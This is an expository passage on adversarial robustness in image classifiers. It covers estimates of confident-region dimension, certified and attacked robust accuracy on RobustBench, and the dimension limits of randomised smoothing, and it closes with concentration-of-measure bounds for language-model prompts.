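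Higher resolution in these experiments simultaneously changed the number of values, the detail in the pictures, the features that the networks learned and the patterns available to an attacker. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues say that it "remains an open question" whether the trend comes mainly from high-dimensional geometry combined with the distribution of the data, or from the architecture of the networks. The answer is clearer for the enlarged digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, where the added dimensions carry no information. The best possible robustness there grows with the size of the image, and the extra fragility comes from the network and its training.

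## How much of the input space a network assigns to one concept

If training makes networks fragile, the trained networks should have some property that robust ones lack. In March 2026, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli proposed that these networks assign too many inputs to each class. They use the term "perceptual manifold" for the set of all images that a network assigns to a class, such as "cat", with a confidence above 0.9. A more neutral term is "confident region". The region for "cat" contains photographs of cats, but also static that nobody would call a cat. They hypothesize that each class's region takes up so much of the input space that every image lies close to all of them, so an attacker needs to make only a small change to an image to move it into the wrong region.

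Under this hypothesis, the cause is the regions of input space that the network assigns to each concept, not the number of pixels or the distribution of photographs. A different training method could change those regions.

### Sampling a confident region

To collect members of a region, Salvatore and colleagues used gradient ascent:

1. Draw an image of uniform static.
2. Move the image a small step in the direction that most increases the logarithm of the network's confidence in the chosen class.
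3. Reset any value that has left the range from 0 to 1 to the nearer limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the confidence passes the threshold.

They collected up to a million samples per class this way. Because the search stops at the threshold, the samples lie just inside the edge of the region and aren't spread evenly through it.

### Two estimates of dimension

They then estimated how many dimensions the samples occupy. The participation ratio uses the variances λ₁, λ₂, … of the samples along their principal components:

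participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

If the samples vary equally in D directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is D. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a soft count, because directions with little variance barely affect it. A few high-variance directions affect it strongly. If 3,071 directions have a variance of 1 and one has a variance of 100, the ratio is only 769, although the samples vary in all 3,072.

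*Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) introduced the two-nearest-neighbour estimate. For each sample, the method divides the distance to the second-nearest sample by the distance to the nearest. If the samples are evenly spread in d dimensions, at least over such short distances, this ratio exceeds a value μ with probability μ^(−d). Half of the samples therefore have a ratio above 1.41 in two dimensions, but above only 1.035 in 20 dimensions. To estimate d, one plots −log(share of samples with a larger ratio) against log(ratio) and takes the slope of the best-fitting line through the origin.

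### The measured dimensions

| Images | Participation ratio | Two-nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Confident region, standard CIFAR-10 network | about 3,060 of 3,072 | |
| Confident region, most robust CIFAR-10 networks | about 250 | at least 150 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs of one class | about 10 | about 24 |
| Confident region, standard ImageNet network | over 130,000 of 150,528 | |
| ImageNet photographs of one class | about 20 | |

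The CIFAR-10 comparison covered 18 networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of networks by their accuracy under strong attacks. Networks with higher robust accuracy had regions that were lower in estimated dimension and farther from the starting static. The average squared ℓ2 distance rose from near zero for the highest-dimensional regions to about 600 for the lowest-dimensional ones. A squared distance of 600 is a distance of about 24, slightly more than the 22.6 that typically separates two random points of the cube. These distances are upper limits, since gradient ascent may miss a closer point. Searches that started from photographs of other classes gave slightly shorter distances, which correlated with the distances from static. Both trends with robust accuracy also appeared on ImageNet.

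Almost all the samples looked like noise, except some from the lowest-dimensional regions of the most robust networks. One network produced recognisable samples for horse, dog and deer, whose regions had participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80. In a less robust network, the regions had ratios between 1,397 and 3,016, and none of the samples were recognisable. For the image encoder CLIP, samples for "a photo of a bedroom" looked like static, as did samples for a string of random letters.

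Salvatore and colleagues infer an "exponential misalignment" between machines and people. They argue that volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so a network's region with 3,060 dimensions contains exponentially more images than a human concept with about 20. They conclude that networks can't become robust unless the dimension of their regions falls to the human level.

### Static in, static out

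The figure of 3,060 may describe the starting images better than it describes the region. Uniform static varies equally in all 3,072 directions, so its true participation ratio is 3,072. A finite sample gives a lower estimate. From the scaling law that Chun and colleagues derive, the expected estimate for N samples of an image with every pixel observed is

1/estimate ≈ 1/N + 1/(true ratio)

For a million samples of random noise, this gives 3,063 for CIFAR-10 and about 130,800 for ImageNet, which are almost exactly the values reported for standard networks.

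Other measurements in the study fit the same explanation. The standard networks' samples have variances around 0.1 in every direction, close to the 1/12 (0.083) of uniform static. Like static, they contain equal amounts of coarse and fine detail. For a million points of static, an extreme-value approximation gives a two-nearest-neighbour estimate of about 470, far below their true dimension of 3,072. The estimate for the region with a participation ratio of 3,016 was at least 470.

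We should expect this if a tiny change to an image of static is enough for a standard network to label it confidently. The samples then barely differ from the starting images, so their participation ratio is close to the maximum whatever the shape of the region.

A critic tested this dependence in a blog post by changing the starting images. When the search began from images of a single uniform colour, the participation ratio was about 3 and the two-nearest-neighbour estimate was about 13. A uniform colour has three components (red, green and blue), so here too the participation ratio matches the number of directions in which the starting images can vary. The post is labelled an early version and gives few details of the set-up, so it is an informal check rather than a replication. But its result agrees with the calculation for static, and neither 3 nor 3,060 can be taken as the dimension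 of the region.

The estimates for robust networks are harder to dismiss because their samples ended far from where they began, and their participation ratio of 250 is very different from that of static. But the ratio still describes only the inputs that gradient ascent reaches from static, which may not be representative of the whole region.

### Every confident region has full dimension

In the ordinary mathematical sense, any confident region that isn't empty has all 3,072 dimensions, in both robust and fragile networks, so its dimension doesn't need to be estimated. A network's confidence varies continuously with its input, so if an image has a confidence of 0.95, every image close enough to it has a confidence above 0.9. The region therefore contains a small ball around that image.

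The set of images that people call cats also has full dimension, because someone who recognises a cat in a photograph will still recognise it after every pixel has changed by an invisible amount, in any combination. The figures of 10 to 24 are for a different set, the photographs in a collection, which leaves out noisy photographs, drawings and other images that people would call cats.

The critic made this point too, and reported that adding noise to images raised both estimates for the human set to about 250, the same as for the most robust networks. The post also suggested surrounding the object with strong noise, and a rough calculation shows how much this could raise the ratio. Suppose photographs have a participation ratio of 10 and pixel values with a standard deviation of 0.25. Shrinking them to 16 by 16 pixels and filling the rest of a 32 by 32 frame with strong noise gives a ratio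 of about 250. Shrinking them further would raise it well above 1,000, and the images would still count as long as people could make out the object. So 250 isn't the true human figure either, because the ratio depends on which acceptable images one includes.

The two-nearest-neighbour estimate has a similar problem. Facco and colleagues took 50,000 points from a flat plane and added slight noise in 20 other directions. With about 1,000 of the points, the estimate was 2. With more points, the nearest neighbours were close enough together for the noise to matter, and the estimate rose. Facco and colleagues recommend looking for a range of sample sizes over which the estimate stays constant. Salvatore and colleagues found no such range for the confident regions, so they report these values as lower limits.

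### Dimension does not fix volume

A network's confidences for the ten CIFAR-10 classes add up to 1, so no image can have a confidence above 0.9 for two classes. The ten regions where one class's confidence is above 0.9 are therefore disjoint, and on average each fills at most a tenth of the input cube. An estimate of 3,060 out of 3,072 dimensions for each region can't mean that the region fills nearly all of the space.

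A region can also fill far less than a tenth of the input space and still produce the same estimate. Suppose a network is confident that an image is "bright" only when its values average more than 0.6. Static images average very close to 0.5, so fewer than one in 10^80 qualifies. Gradient ascent would raise every value by about 0.1 and stop. The samples would still vary almost independently in every direction except overall brightness, so their participation ratio would be about 3,071, apart from sampling error.

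Salvatore and colleagues explain the link between dimension and distance with a simplified model, in which the region is a solid ellipsoid with d dimensions, placed at random in a D-dimensional cube. If R is the root-mean-square length of its semi-axes, the average squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is approximately

(D − d)/6 + (max{0, √(d/6) − R})²

The difference between two random points has a variance of 1/6 in each coordinate. Moving a point to the ellipsoid requires removing its whole offset in the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid is flat. In the other d directions, the point only has to be moved as far as the surface.

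The formula depends on size as much as on dimension. When R is close to zero, the squared distance is D/6, or 512 for CIFAR-10, whatever d is. When d equals D, the region is a ball, and the distance falls to zero only once R reaches about 22.6. A ball of that radius covers about half of the cube. If the radius is reduced by 1, nearly every point is still within about 1.7 of the ball, but the ball covers only about five millionths of the cube. With d fixed at D, changing R alone therefore changes both the distance and the volume. Concentration of measure allows a region to have a small volume and still be close to nearly every point, and the critic gives thin tubes and scattered dust as other examples.

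### Exponentially many accepted inputs

Standard networks probably do accept exponentially many images that people reject, although the dimension estimates don't support this claim. The distances are better evidence. Squared distances near zero suggest, on a cautious reading, that at least half of the cube lies within 5 of a confident region. If so, we can pick images from the region, each more than 5 from the others, until no more fit. Every image in the region is then within 5 of a picked one, so half of the cube is within 10 of a picked one. A ball of radius 10 in 3,072 dimensions has a volume of about 3 × 10^−394, so we must have picked more than 10^393 images. Judging by the samples, nearly all of them would look like static.

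People also accept exponentially many images. If each value in a photograph of a cat can stay the same or move one brightness step up or down, there are about 10^1466 versions of the photograph, and they all look identical. The standard network differs in that the images it accepts are scattered throughout the static, whereas those that people accept surround recognisable pictures.

This argument gives no information about the most robust networks. At a distance of 24, a region could in principle be a single small cluster.

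### Counting inputs by score

The critic suspects that the confident regions have a large volume, but points out that the study never measured it. A large volume is easy to measure by feeding the network random noise and counting how often its confidence exceeds 0.9, much as Burfitt and colleagues did for decision boundaries. The gradient ascent already provides this count at its first step, because a starting image that needs no change is a random point inside the region.

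*Gradient-based Wang-Landau Algorithm* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to directly measuring regions too small to hit by chance. It adapts a method from physics to estimate how many inputs produce each value of a network's score. A random walk moves through the input space and tallies the scores it visits. The walk is biased towards scores with low tallies, so it eventually visits rare and common scores equally often, and the size of the correction this requires shows how rare each score is. On black-and-white images of 5 by 5 pixels, of which there are only about 34 million, the estimate almost exactly matched a complete count.

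They then applied the method to a small network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones with 97.8% accuracy. The network's score is negative for one digit and positive for the other. Most images in the input space scored around −55, far below the scores of real digits, which were between −20 and 12. Images that scored −20 were rarer than images scoring around −55 by a factor of about e^2000, and those that scored 18 were rarer by a factor of about e^5500.

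The last figure is impossible. There are 256^784 images of this size, or about e^4347, so no score that occurs can be rarer than one in e^4347. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge they have no proof that their combined method converges. But if the estimates are even roughly right, the network confidently gives one label to nearly the whole cube and the other to a vanishingly small share of it. Both regions are full-dimensional, so in this trained network a region's dimension would not indicate its volume.

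None of the hundreds of images they inspected was recognisable, including those with the same scores as real digits. This supports the idea that most of the inputs a network accepts would mean nothing to people, without requiring an estimate of dimension.

A later paper, *Evaluation of human-model prediction difference on the Internet Scale of Data* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), combines such counts with human ratings. People rate a sample of inputs at each score, and the method averages their ratings, weighted by the counts. The result estimates the share of a model's accepted inputs that would also satisfy a person. The paper applies the method to language models, but the same calculation for an image class would test the claim of misalignment directly.

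### An earlier study with the opposite correlation

*What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022), which shares two authors with the 2026 paper, studied confident regions with a different method and found that higher dimension was associated with greater robustness. To measure the region for one class, the researchers started from a photograph of another class and allowed the image to change only within a random flat subspace of d dimensions. They looked for the smallest d at which gradient-based optimisation could reach 50% confidence in the target class. Two flat subspaces generally meet only if their dimensions add up to at least that of the whole space, here 3,072, so they took 3,072 − d as the dimension of the region. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the estimated dimension was above 3,000 for every class.

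Wider networks and networks with more training data had higher-dimensional regions, while networks trained on random labels had lower-dimensional ones. Across many networks, higher dimension correlated with better accuracy under Gaussian noise and 15 common kinds of image corruption. The only exception found was averaging the predictions of several networks, which improved performance but lowered the dimension.

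The two studies measured different kinds of robustness, so they don't flatly contradict each other. The later one concerns worst-case changes, and a network can resist those better than usual but cope worse with random noise, as Ford and colleagues' adversarially trained digit network did. The papers also define "dimension" differently. Fort and colleagues define it by the range of directions in which the region is visible from the starting photograph. By that definition, a solid ball whose radius is half the distance to its centre has a dimension of about 768 in a 3,072-dimensional space, and a half-space has full dimension however far away it is. Still, a general rule that lower dimension means better perception doesn't fit both sets of results, and the 2026 paper doesn't cite the earlier one.

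### From correlation to a test

Across the 18 networks, gradient ascent from static tends to have to travel farther, and to end in a narrower range of images, in networks that resist attacks better. The method itself produces part of the correlation with range, because samples that hardly move must keep the high participation ratio of static, but this doesn't bias the distances.

Differences in confidence may also contribute. On ImageNet, robust networks typically give the photographs they label correctly a confidence of 60% to 70%, while standard networks often exceed 85%. The ImageNet threshold was 80%, so the robust networks' regions excluded many photographs that those networks labelled correctly. With two labels, a confidence of 90% requires a gap of about 2.2 between the scores. Halving a linear classifier's scores therefore doubles the distance from the boundary at which it reaches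 90% confidence, without changing its robust accuracy. A fairer comparison would set each network's threshold relative to its confidence on real photographs.

The stronger claim, that robustness requires low-dimensional regions, is false in general. Consider the earlier classifier that divides images at an average brightness of 0.5, but with one class above 0.6 and the other below 0.4. An attacker who changes each value by up to 8/255 can never fool it. If its confidence switches sharply at 0.5, its two confident regions each fill about half of the cube, and samples of them collected from static would have close to the maximum participation ratio. The classifier is robust because none of the data lie near the boundary, even though nearly all static does. For photographs, distances from static agree with distances from real images, which suggests that current networks do not get their robustness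 from such a separation.

An experiment could settle whether wide regions cause fragility in image classifiers. Salvatore and colleagues emphasise that training can reduce the extent of a region but not the number of pixels. Researchers could train networks to give low confidence to static and everything near it, without showing them adversarial versions of photographs. If the networks' regions shrank and moved away from static while attacks on photographs succeeded as often as before, the hypothesis would be wrong.

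## Measuring the reliable fraction in trained networks

The reliable fraction for photographs is a more direct sign of fragility than how close a network's confident regions come to random static. Researchers estimate this fraction by attacking test images or by proving that no attack of a given size can succeed. High dimension makes some ways of measuring it unworkable but doesn't affect others.

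### Covering and sampling

A tester can't check every cell of a grid over the input space. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so dividing the range of each into just ten parts gives 10^3072 cells. Checking every small change to a single image is also infeasible. If an attacker may raise or lower each value by up to eight brightness steps, each has up to 17 possibilities, and the image has up to about 10^3780 versions.

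The number of random samples needed to estimate a compliance fraction doesn't depend on the input's dimension. If the network breaks the rule on a share p of inputs, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent draws is (1 − p)^n. For p = 0.1% and n = 3,000, this is about 5%, so a tester who sees no failures in 3,000 draws can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 0.1%. The same bound holds for inputs with three coordinates or three million, because the formula depends only on p and n.

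If n draws produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n, so bounding the rate at one in a million takes about 3 million draws without a failure. Rarer failures, such as the unlikely language-model outputs that Wu and Hilton studied, require other methods. The limit also applies only to the distribution that the tester sampled.

The reliable fraction is a compliance fraction for a stricter rule, that no point within ε of the input breaks the original rule. Sampling inputs works just as well for this rule. With 10,000 test images, the sampling error for a fraction near 74% is about 0.9 percentage points. But high dimension makes it hard to decide whether a particular image meets the stricter rule. Random changes are a poor test, because a network can follow the original rule after thousands of them and still break it after a much smaller change in the right direction.

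### Upper bounds from attacks, lower bounds from certificates

An attack searches near an image for an input that the network gets wrong, usually by following the gradient. Finding one proves that the image is not reliable, but a failed search may have missed an error. The share of images for which the attack finds no error is therefore an upper bound on the reliable fraction, apart from sampling error. Most papers report this share as robust accuracy.

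A certificate is a proof that no change of up to ε to an image can alter the network's label. Certification methods that scale to larger networks are conservative, so they sometimes fail to certify a reliable image, as Agarwal's verifier may have done with its larger boxes. The share of correctly labelled images with a certificate is therefore a lower bound on the reliable fraction.

The two bounds can be very close. The RobustBench ranking includes a five-layer network from *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2020). For ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255, 32.24% of CIFAR-10 test images have a certificate and 32.64% are still classified correctly under attack, so we know the network's reliable fraction on these images to within half a percentage point. But the network labels only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly. The most robust networks classify many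 more images correctly under attack, but their scores are not proven.

Several scores on the ranking fell when testers used stronger attacks. The standard test, AutoAttack, combines four attacks. One defence with an unusual kind of neuron scored 18.50% under AutoAttack but 7.40% under attacks run for longer. Another defence's score fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when testers reused adversarial images made for the network it was based on.

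MeanSparse had a similar problem. It removes small variations in the internal signals of an already robust network, which can also deprive an attacker of a useful gradient. Adding it to the best CIFAR-10 network appeared to raise robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%. Testers then replaced the removal step with a smooth approximation when calculating gradients, and robust accuracy fell to 73.10%, slightly below the original network's. On another network, an apparent gain of one point became a loss of about two points.

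### Current robust accuracy

The highest robust accuracy for CIFAR-10 on RobustBench is 73.71%, for ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255, but the ranking is out of date. Bunzel (2026) surveyed RobustBench's 186 robust networks in *VanillaBench* and found none more recent than 2024. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports 74.97% under AutoAttack for a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and learns which patches to relate to each other. The network labelled 95.76% of unaltered images correctly.

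| Year | Highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.04% |
| 2019 | 59.53% |
| 2020 | 65.87% |
| 2021 | 66.56% |
| 2023 | 71.07% |
| 2024 | 73.71% |
| 2025 | 74.97% |

The 2023 figure comes from a network by Peng and colleagues, whose result was still the best when Wu and colleagues wrote their paper. The number of dimensions, the test images and the permitted changes all stayed the same over these seven years, so none of them can explain why the 2018 network failed on more than half of the images.

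Much of the improvement came from more training data. Wu and colleagues trained on both real images and images from a diffusion model. In a shorter comparison, a network trained only on the real images had a robust accuracy of 56.85%, while one trained on a mix of 90% generated images reached 73.77%. This test used a weaker attack than AutoAttack, but the 17-point gap fits Prach and Lampert's finding that robust classifiers need a lot of data.

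For ImageNet, the highest robust accuracy on RobustBench is 62.12% at a distance of 4/255, half that used for CIFAR-10. That network also uses MeanSparse and has been tested only with AutoAttack, so its true robustness may be lower. *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, a 2025 conference paper, reports 71.54% under AutoAttack, achieved with larger networks and more generated training images. The two numbers are directly comparable only if they were measured at the same distance.

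These measurements also show that the compliance fraction can be far larger than the reliable fraction in real networks. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network on the ranking labels 94.78% of test images correctly, but none of them under attack. The top-ranked network labels slightly fewer correctly, 93.68%, but still labels almost four-fifths of those correctly under attack. Bunzel compared each robust network with an ordinary one of the same or a related design and found that the robust networks' ordinary accuracy was lower by an average of 7.6 points for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 8.5 points for ImageNet. On average, then, networks with a larger reliable fraction have a somewhat smaller compliance fraction.

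### What these fractions rule out

The inevitability theorems apply to every classifier, so a single reliable one can show that a theorem's assumptions don't hold for the data. Suppose a theorem implies that, when its assumptions hold, any classifier is reliable on at most 1% of inputs at distance ε. If one network is certified reliable on 30% of photographs at that distance, photographs don't satisfy those assumptions. Resisting known attacks is weaker evidence, since a better attack might lower the fraction.

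The five-layer network mislabels 55% of CIFAR-10 test images, so its error set holds more than half the measure, enough to test concentration of measure directly. If the space were concentrated, nearly all images would lie within a small distance ε of that set. But 32% of the images have a certificate at ε = 8/255, so they lie farther than that from the error set. The concentration function for these photographs, in ℓ∞ distance, is therefore at least about 0.32 at ε = 8/255, whereas concentration would require a value close to zero. This assumes that no photograph of another class is within 8/255 of a certified one, which agrees with the separation that Yang and colleagues measured. Prescott and colleagues had reached the same conclusion using an error set they designed for the purpose, rather than one produced by training.

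Geometry could still impose a milder limit. If no classifier could exceed 85% at this distance, all of these measurements would look the same.

One proposed ceiling on robust accuracy comes from how far an attack is allowed to change an image. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) measured how robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 grows with network size and the amount and quality of training data. They predicted that further scaling would raise accuracy slowly, levelling off at about 90%. They then showed people some of the attacked images that had fooled their best network, which is at the top of RobustBench. They estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%, because some attacked images no longer looked like their original class. The rule that an attacked image keeps its original label is therefore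 sometimes wrong at 8/255, and a network that breaks it on those images isn't making a mistake.

### A vote over noisy copies

Certificates for large networks need a method that doesn't analyse the network layer by layer. Randomised smoothing is one, and it depends only on the network's accuracy in noise. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved its exact guarantee for ℓ2 changes. The method turns any base classifier into a new, smoothed classifier:

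1. Make many copies of the input and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value.
2. Let the base classifier label each copy.
3. Output the label with the most votes.

Let p be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label. If p is above one half, the smoothed classifier gives the same label to every input within an ℓ2 distance of

R = σΦ^(−1)(p)

where Φ is again the standard normal distribution function.

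The proof of this depends on how quickly the winning label can lose votes as an attacker moves the input. Cohen and colleagues show that, among all base classifiers with the same p at the original input, the label loses votes fastest when the decision boundary is flat and perpendicular to the attacker's move. After a move of length r, the winning label's vote share is at least Φ(Φ^(−1)(p) − r/σ), which stays above one half until r reaches R. A half-space is therefore the worst case for the vote, although it is the best case in the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality.

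Suppose σ is 0.25 and the base classifier labels 99,000 of 100,000 noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image "cat". With 99.9% confidence, the true probability of that label is at least 98.9%. Φ^(−1)(0.989) is about 2.29, so the certified radius is 0.57. If an attacker moves the image by 0.4, at least 75% of noisy copies still get the label "cat". The noise moves the image by about 13.9, which is about 24 times the certified radius.

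The base classifier has to recognise images under that much noise, so Cohen and colleagues trained it on noisy images. The certified radius also grows slowly with the number of votes. Even 100,000 unanimous votes certify a radius of only about 3.8σ, and a million would certify about 4.3σ. In 2019, certifying one ImageNet photograph with 100,000 votes took 110 seconds, while an ordinary prediction from 100 votes took 0.15 seconds.

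Smoothing allows a similar test of an inevitability theorem on much larger images. Cohen and colleagues certified 500 ImageNet photographs at several noise levels. The table's last column gives the limit that would apply if photographs filled the cube evenly, the case that Shafahi and colleagues' theorem covers best. This limit follows from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality and each classifier's error rate.

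| ℓ2 distance | Correct without attack | Certified at this distance | Limit if images filled the cube evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 21% |
| 1 | 57% | 37% | 1% |
| 2 | 57% | 19% | 0.00007% |
| 3 | 44% | 12% | practically 0% |

The certified shares exceed the limit at every distance, by far more than the sampling error of about four points. Although these figures are from 2019, they show that the limit doesn't apply to ImageNet photographs, provided that such small changes don't alter what a photograph depicts.

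### Smoothing against ℓ∞ changes

The formula for R doesn't include the number of dimensions, but the ℓ∞ guarantee depends on it. Changing each of n values by ε moves the image an ℓ2 distance of ε√n, so an ℓ2 radius of R guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only R/√n. In the example above, the ℓ2 radius of 0.57 gives an ℓ∞ radius of 0.0103, or 2.6 brightness steps. For an ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values, the same ℓ2 radius gives less than 0.4 of a step. Guaranteeing an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255 at that size would require an ℓ2 radius of 6.1, twice the largest in the table.

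Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise might give similarly good guarantees for other distances. Two groups showed in 2020 that this doesn't work for ℓ∞. In *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) proved that if the noise is independent and identically distributed across the values of an image, the largest certifiable ℓ∞ radius shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n for a fixed noise level and fixed vote shares.

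Their proof uses a base classifier that depends only on the sum of the input values. The noise in the sum has a standard deviation of σ√n, because independent noise largely cancels. An attacker who raises every value by ε shifts the sum by nε. This shift exceeds the noise once ε is on the order of σ/√n. A certificate based only on vote shares must hold for every base classifier with those shares, including this one.

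For σ = 0.25 and vote shares of 99% and 1%, their bound limits the certifiable change to about 8 brightness steps for a CIFAR-10 image and 1.2 for a 224 by 224 photograph. Gaussian noise achieves about a third of this, so other noise of this kind could improve on it only by a constant factor. Uniform noise with the same standard deviation does far worse, with a largest certifiable change below 0.08 of a step even for a CIFAR-10 image.

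In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify $\ell_\infty$ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) dropped the assumption of independence. A guarantee that holds for every base classifier requires noisy copies of the original and attacked images to be hard to tell apart, because the guarantee would fail for a classifier that could distinguish them. An ℓ∞ attacker can move an image a long ℓ2 distance in many perpendicular directions, so the noise must be wide in all of them. Blum, Dick and colleagues proved that the noise variance must grow in proportion to n for 99% of the values.

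Suppose we want to certify changes of 8/255 whenever the winning label leads the runner-up by more than half of the votes. Their bound requires root-mean-square noise of at least 0.61 for a 224 by 224 photograph and 2.7 for a 1,000 by 1,000 one, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. They conclude that as images get larger, the noise will eventually overwhelm the useful information. They also show that the simple method of dividing the ℓ2 radius by √n is almost the best smoothing can do.

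That conclusion depends on how much noise an image can withstand, which also changes with resolution. Cohen and colleagues point out that a larger version of a picture stays recognisable under stronger noise. If higher resolution only repeats pixels, as in the enlarged digits, a base classifier that averages each b by b block can withstand noise b times as strong. The certified ℓ2 radius and √n then both grow by a factor of b, so the certified ℓ∞ radius stays the same. The extra dimensions reduce it only to the extent that they carry new detail. Neighbouring pixels in real photographs are similar but not identical, so the ℓ∞ radius should shrink with resolution, but by less than if every added pixel carried entirely new detail.

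The two theorems limit what anyone can prove from vote shares, not the reliable fraction itself. An image may withstand much larger changes than its certificate covers, and the robust ImageNet networks that withstand AutoAttack at 4/255 don't use smoothing.

### Attempts to get past the limit

Later work has tried to use more information than a single vote share. The 2023 review *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* found much theory about the dimension problem but little work on solving it. One of the few proposals it describes, double sampling randomised smoothing, counts votes under two noise distributions instead of one. A base classifier that depends only on the sum of the values would have to match both counts, which rules out some of the worst cases in the proofs.

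*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) splits an image into two smaller images, each with half the pixels, and smooths them separately. Because neighbouring pixels are similar, each half still shows most of the picture. For noise of a given length, this raises the upper limit on the ℓ2 radius by a factor of about 2.8, but the limit still falls as 1/√n.

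The paper starts from a 2021 result by Wu and colleagues (not the group that trained the vision transformer) that, for any continuous noise symmetric about zero, even the certifiable ℓ2 radius is at most 5/√n times a typical length of the noise. This is consistent with the formula for R, which doesn't contain n, because the length of Gaussian noise is about σ√n. The two square roots cancel, so the limit is about 5σ in any dimension. The ℓ2 radius shrinks only if the total length of the noise stays fixed as dimensions are added, which means less noise per pixel.

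### Other images and other changes

All of these fractions are for test images from the same collections as the training images. Researchers have used the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images for years and have repeatedly chosen designs that score well on them. A robust accuracy of 75% on CIFAR-10 doesn't measure the reliable fraction for photographs from another camera, for drawings or for static.

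Each of these fractions also applies to only one distance measure. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten networks from the CIFAR-10 ranking with ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks (ℓ1 distance is the sum of the absolute changes) and concludes that testing several distances reveals worst-case failures that testing only one would miss. The attacks included ℓ∞ changes as large as 0.3, or about 77 brightness steps, so some of these failures may come from changes that people would easily notice.

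Many harmless changes are large in all these distances. Shifting a photograph of a fence sideways by one pixel can turn black pixels white and white pixels black, but the photograph still shows the same fence. A certificate at 8/255 doesn't cover that shift, a new camera angle or rain.

Resistance to small changes doesn't guarantee sensible behaviour elsewhere either. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) examined four ImageNet networks adversarially trained at 4/255 and 17 other robust networks from RobustBench. As its title indicates, such networks can withstand small changes without categorizing images as people do.

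## Language models and the space of prompts

Most of the theorems about images assume that pixel values can change by tiny amounts. A language model instead takes a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so the smallest edit replaces, adds or removes one token. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^5000 different prompts of 1,000 tokens.

Nearly all possible prompts are gibberish. If someone writing a sensible prompt has, on average, 20 reasonable choices for each token, then about 10^1301 prompts are sensible, or one in 10^3699. The compliance fraction over all possible prompts therefore gives almost no information about sensible ones, just as the fraction over all possible images, nearly all of which are static, gives almost none about photographs.

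Realistic word frequencies don't solve this problem. In one distribution that Wu and Hilton used, English words are about as common as in real text, but each is drawn independently of the others. One sample includes the words "is invent School not found from cm an in one to shooting".

A useful measure therefore has to come from how people use the model. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) argues that people must state what a model will be used for and which outcomes are failures before they can assess its reliability. The intended use corresponds to the measure μ, and the definition of failure corresponds to the rule. The same model can have different compliance fractions for a tutoring service and a law firm.

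### Concentration for independent tokens

The concentration argument does carry over to text if distance is the number of replaced tokens. Mahloujifar and colleagues use an inequality by the mathematician Michel Talagrand. Suppose the n tokens of a prompt are independent, though each position may have its own distribution. If the error set E has probability μ(E), the share of prompts within b replacements of an error is at least

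1 − exp(−b²/n) / μ(E)

For n = 1,000 and an error set of probability 10^−6, this share is 99% when b = 136. The size of the vocabulary doesn't affect the result.

Longer prompts require more replacements, but these make up a smaller share of the prompt. For the same error probability, the table gives the number of replacements that is enough for 99% of prompts:

| Prompt length in tokens | Replacements | Share of the prompt |
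|---|---|---|
| 100 | 43 | 43% |
| 1,000 | 136 | 14% |
| 10,000 | 430 | 4.3% |
| 100,000 | 1,358 | 1.4% |

The bound of 136 replacements is fairly tight. Suppose each token is capitalised with probability one half, and a model fails on prompts with at least 576 capitalised tokens out of 1,000. About one prompt in a million meets this condition. For 99% of prompts, meeting it takes up to 113 replacements, so no general theorem could lower the bound below 113.

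### Why real text is different

In real text, each token depends on the ones before it. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) writes the probability of a generated text as a product of conditional probabilities, one for each token given all the earlier ones. Talagrand's inequality requires each token to be independent of the earlier ones.

Without independence, the conclusion can fail. Suppose one prompt in a million is in Welsh, the rest are in English, and a model fails only when most of a prompt is in Welsh. The error set again has probability 10^−6, but an attacker would have to replace about 500 tokens of a 1,000-token English prompt to reach it.

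A density ceiling, which Shafahi and colleagues used for images, would not let us avoid the independence assumption if sensible prompts are as rare as in the earlier example. The density of sensible prompts would then be at least 10^3699 times that of the uniform measure. For 1,000 tokens, we can conclude nothing from the argument once the ceiling exceeds about 10^434, even if the attacker may replace every token.

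Some concentration remains in the process that generates the text. A program can write a prompt by drawing an independent random number for each token and using it, along with the earlier tokens, to choose that token. The theorem applies to these random numbers, so changing at most 136 of them can turn 99% of the prompts into errors. But changing one number can alter every token after it. As with Fawzi and colleagues' image generators, a small change to the random numbers matters only if it leads to a small change in the output. *Computational Concentration of Measure* also extends its results to random processes, but states that its attacks do not rule out robust classifiers for inputs such as images or voice.

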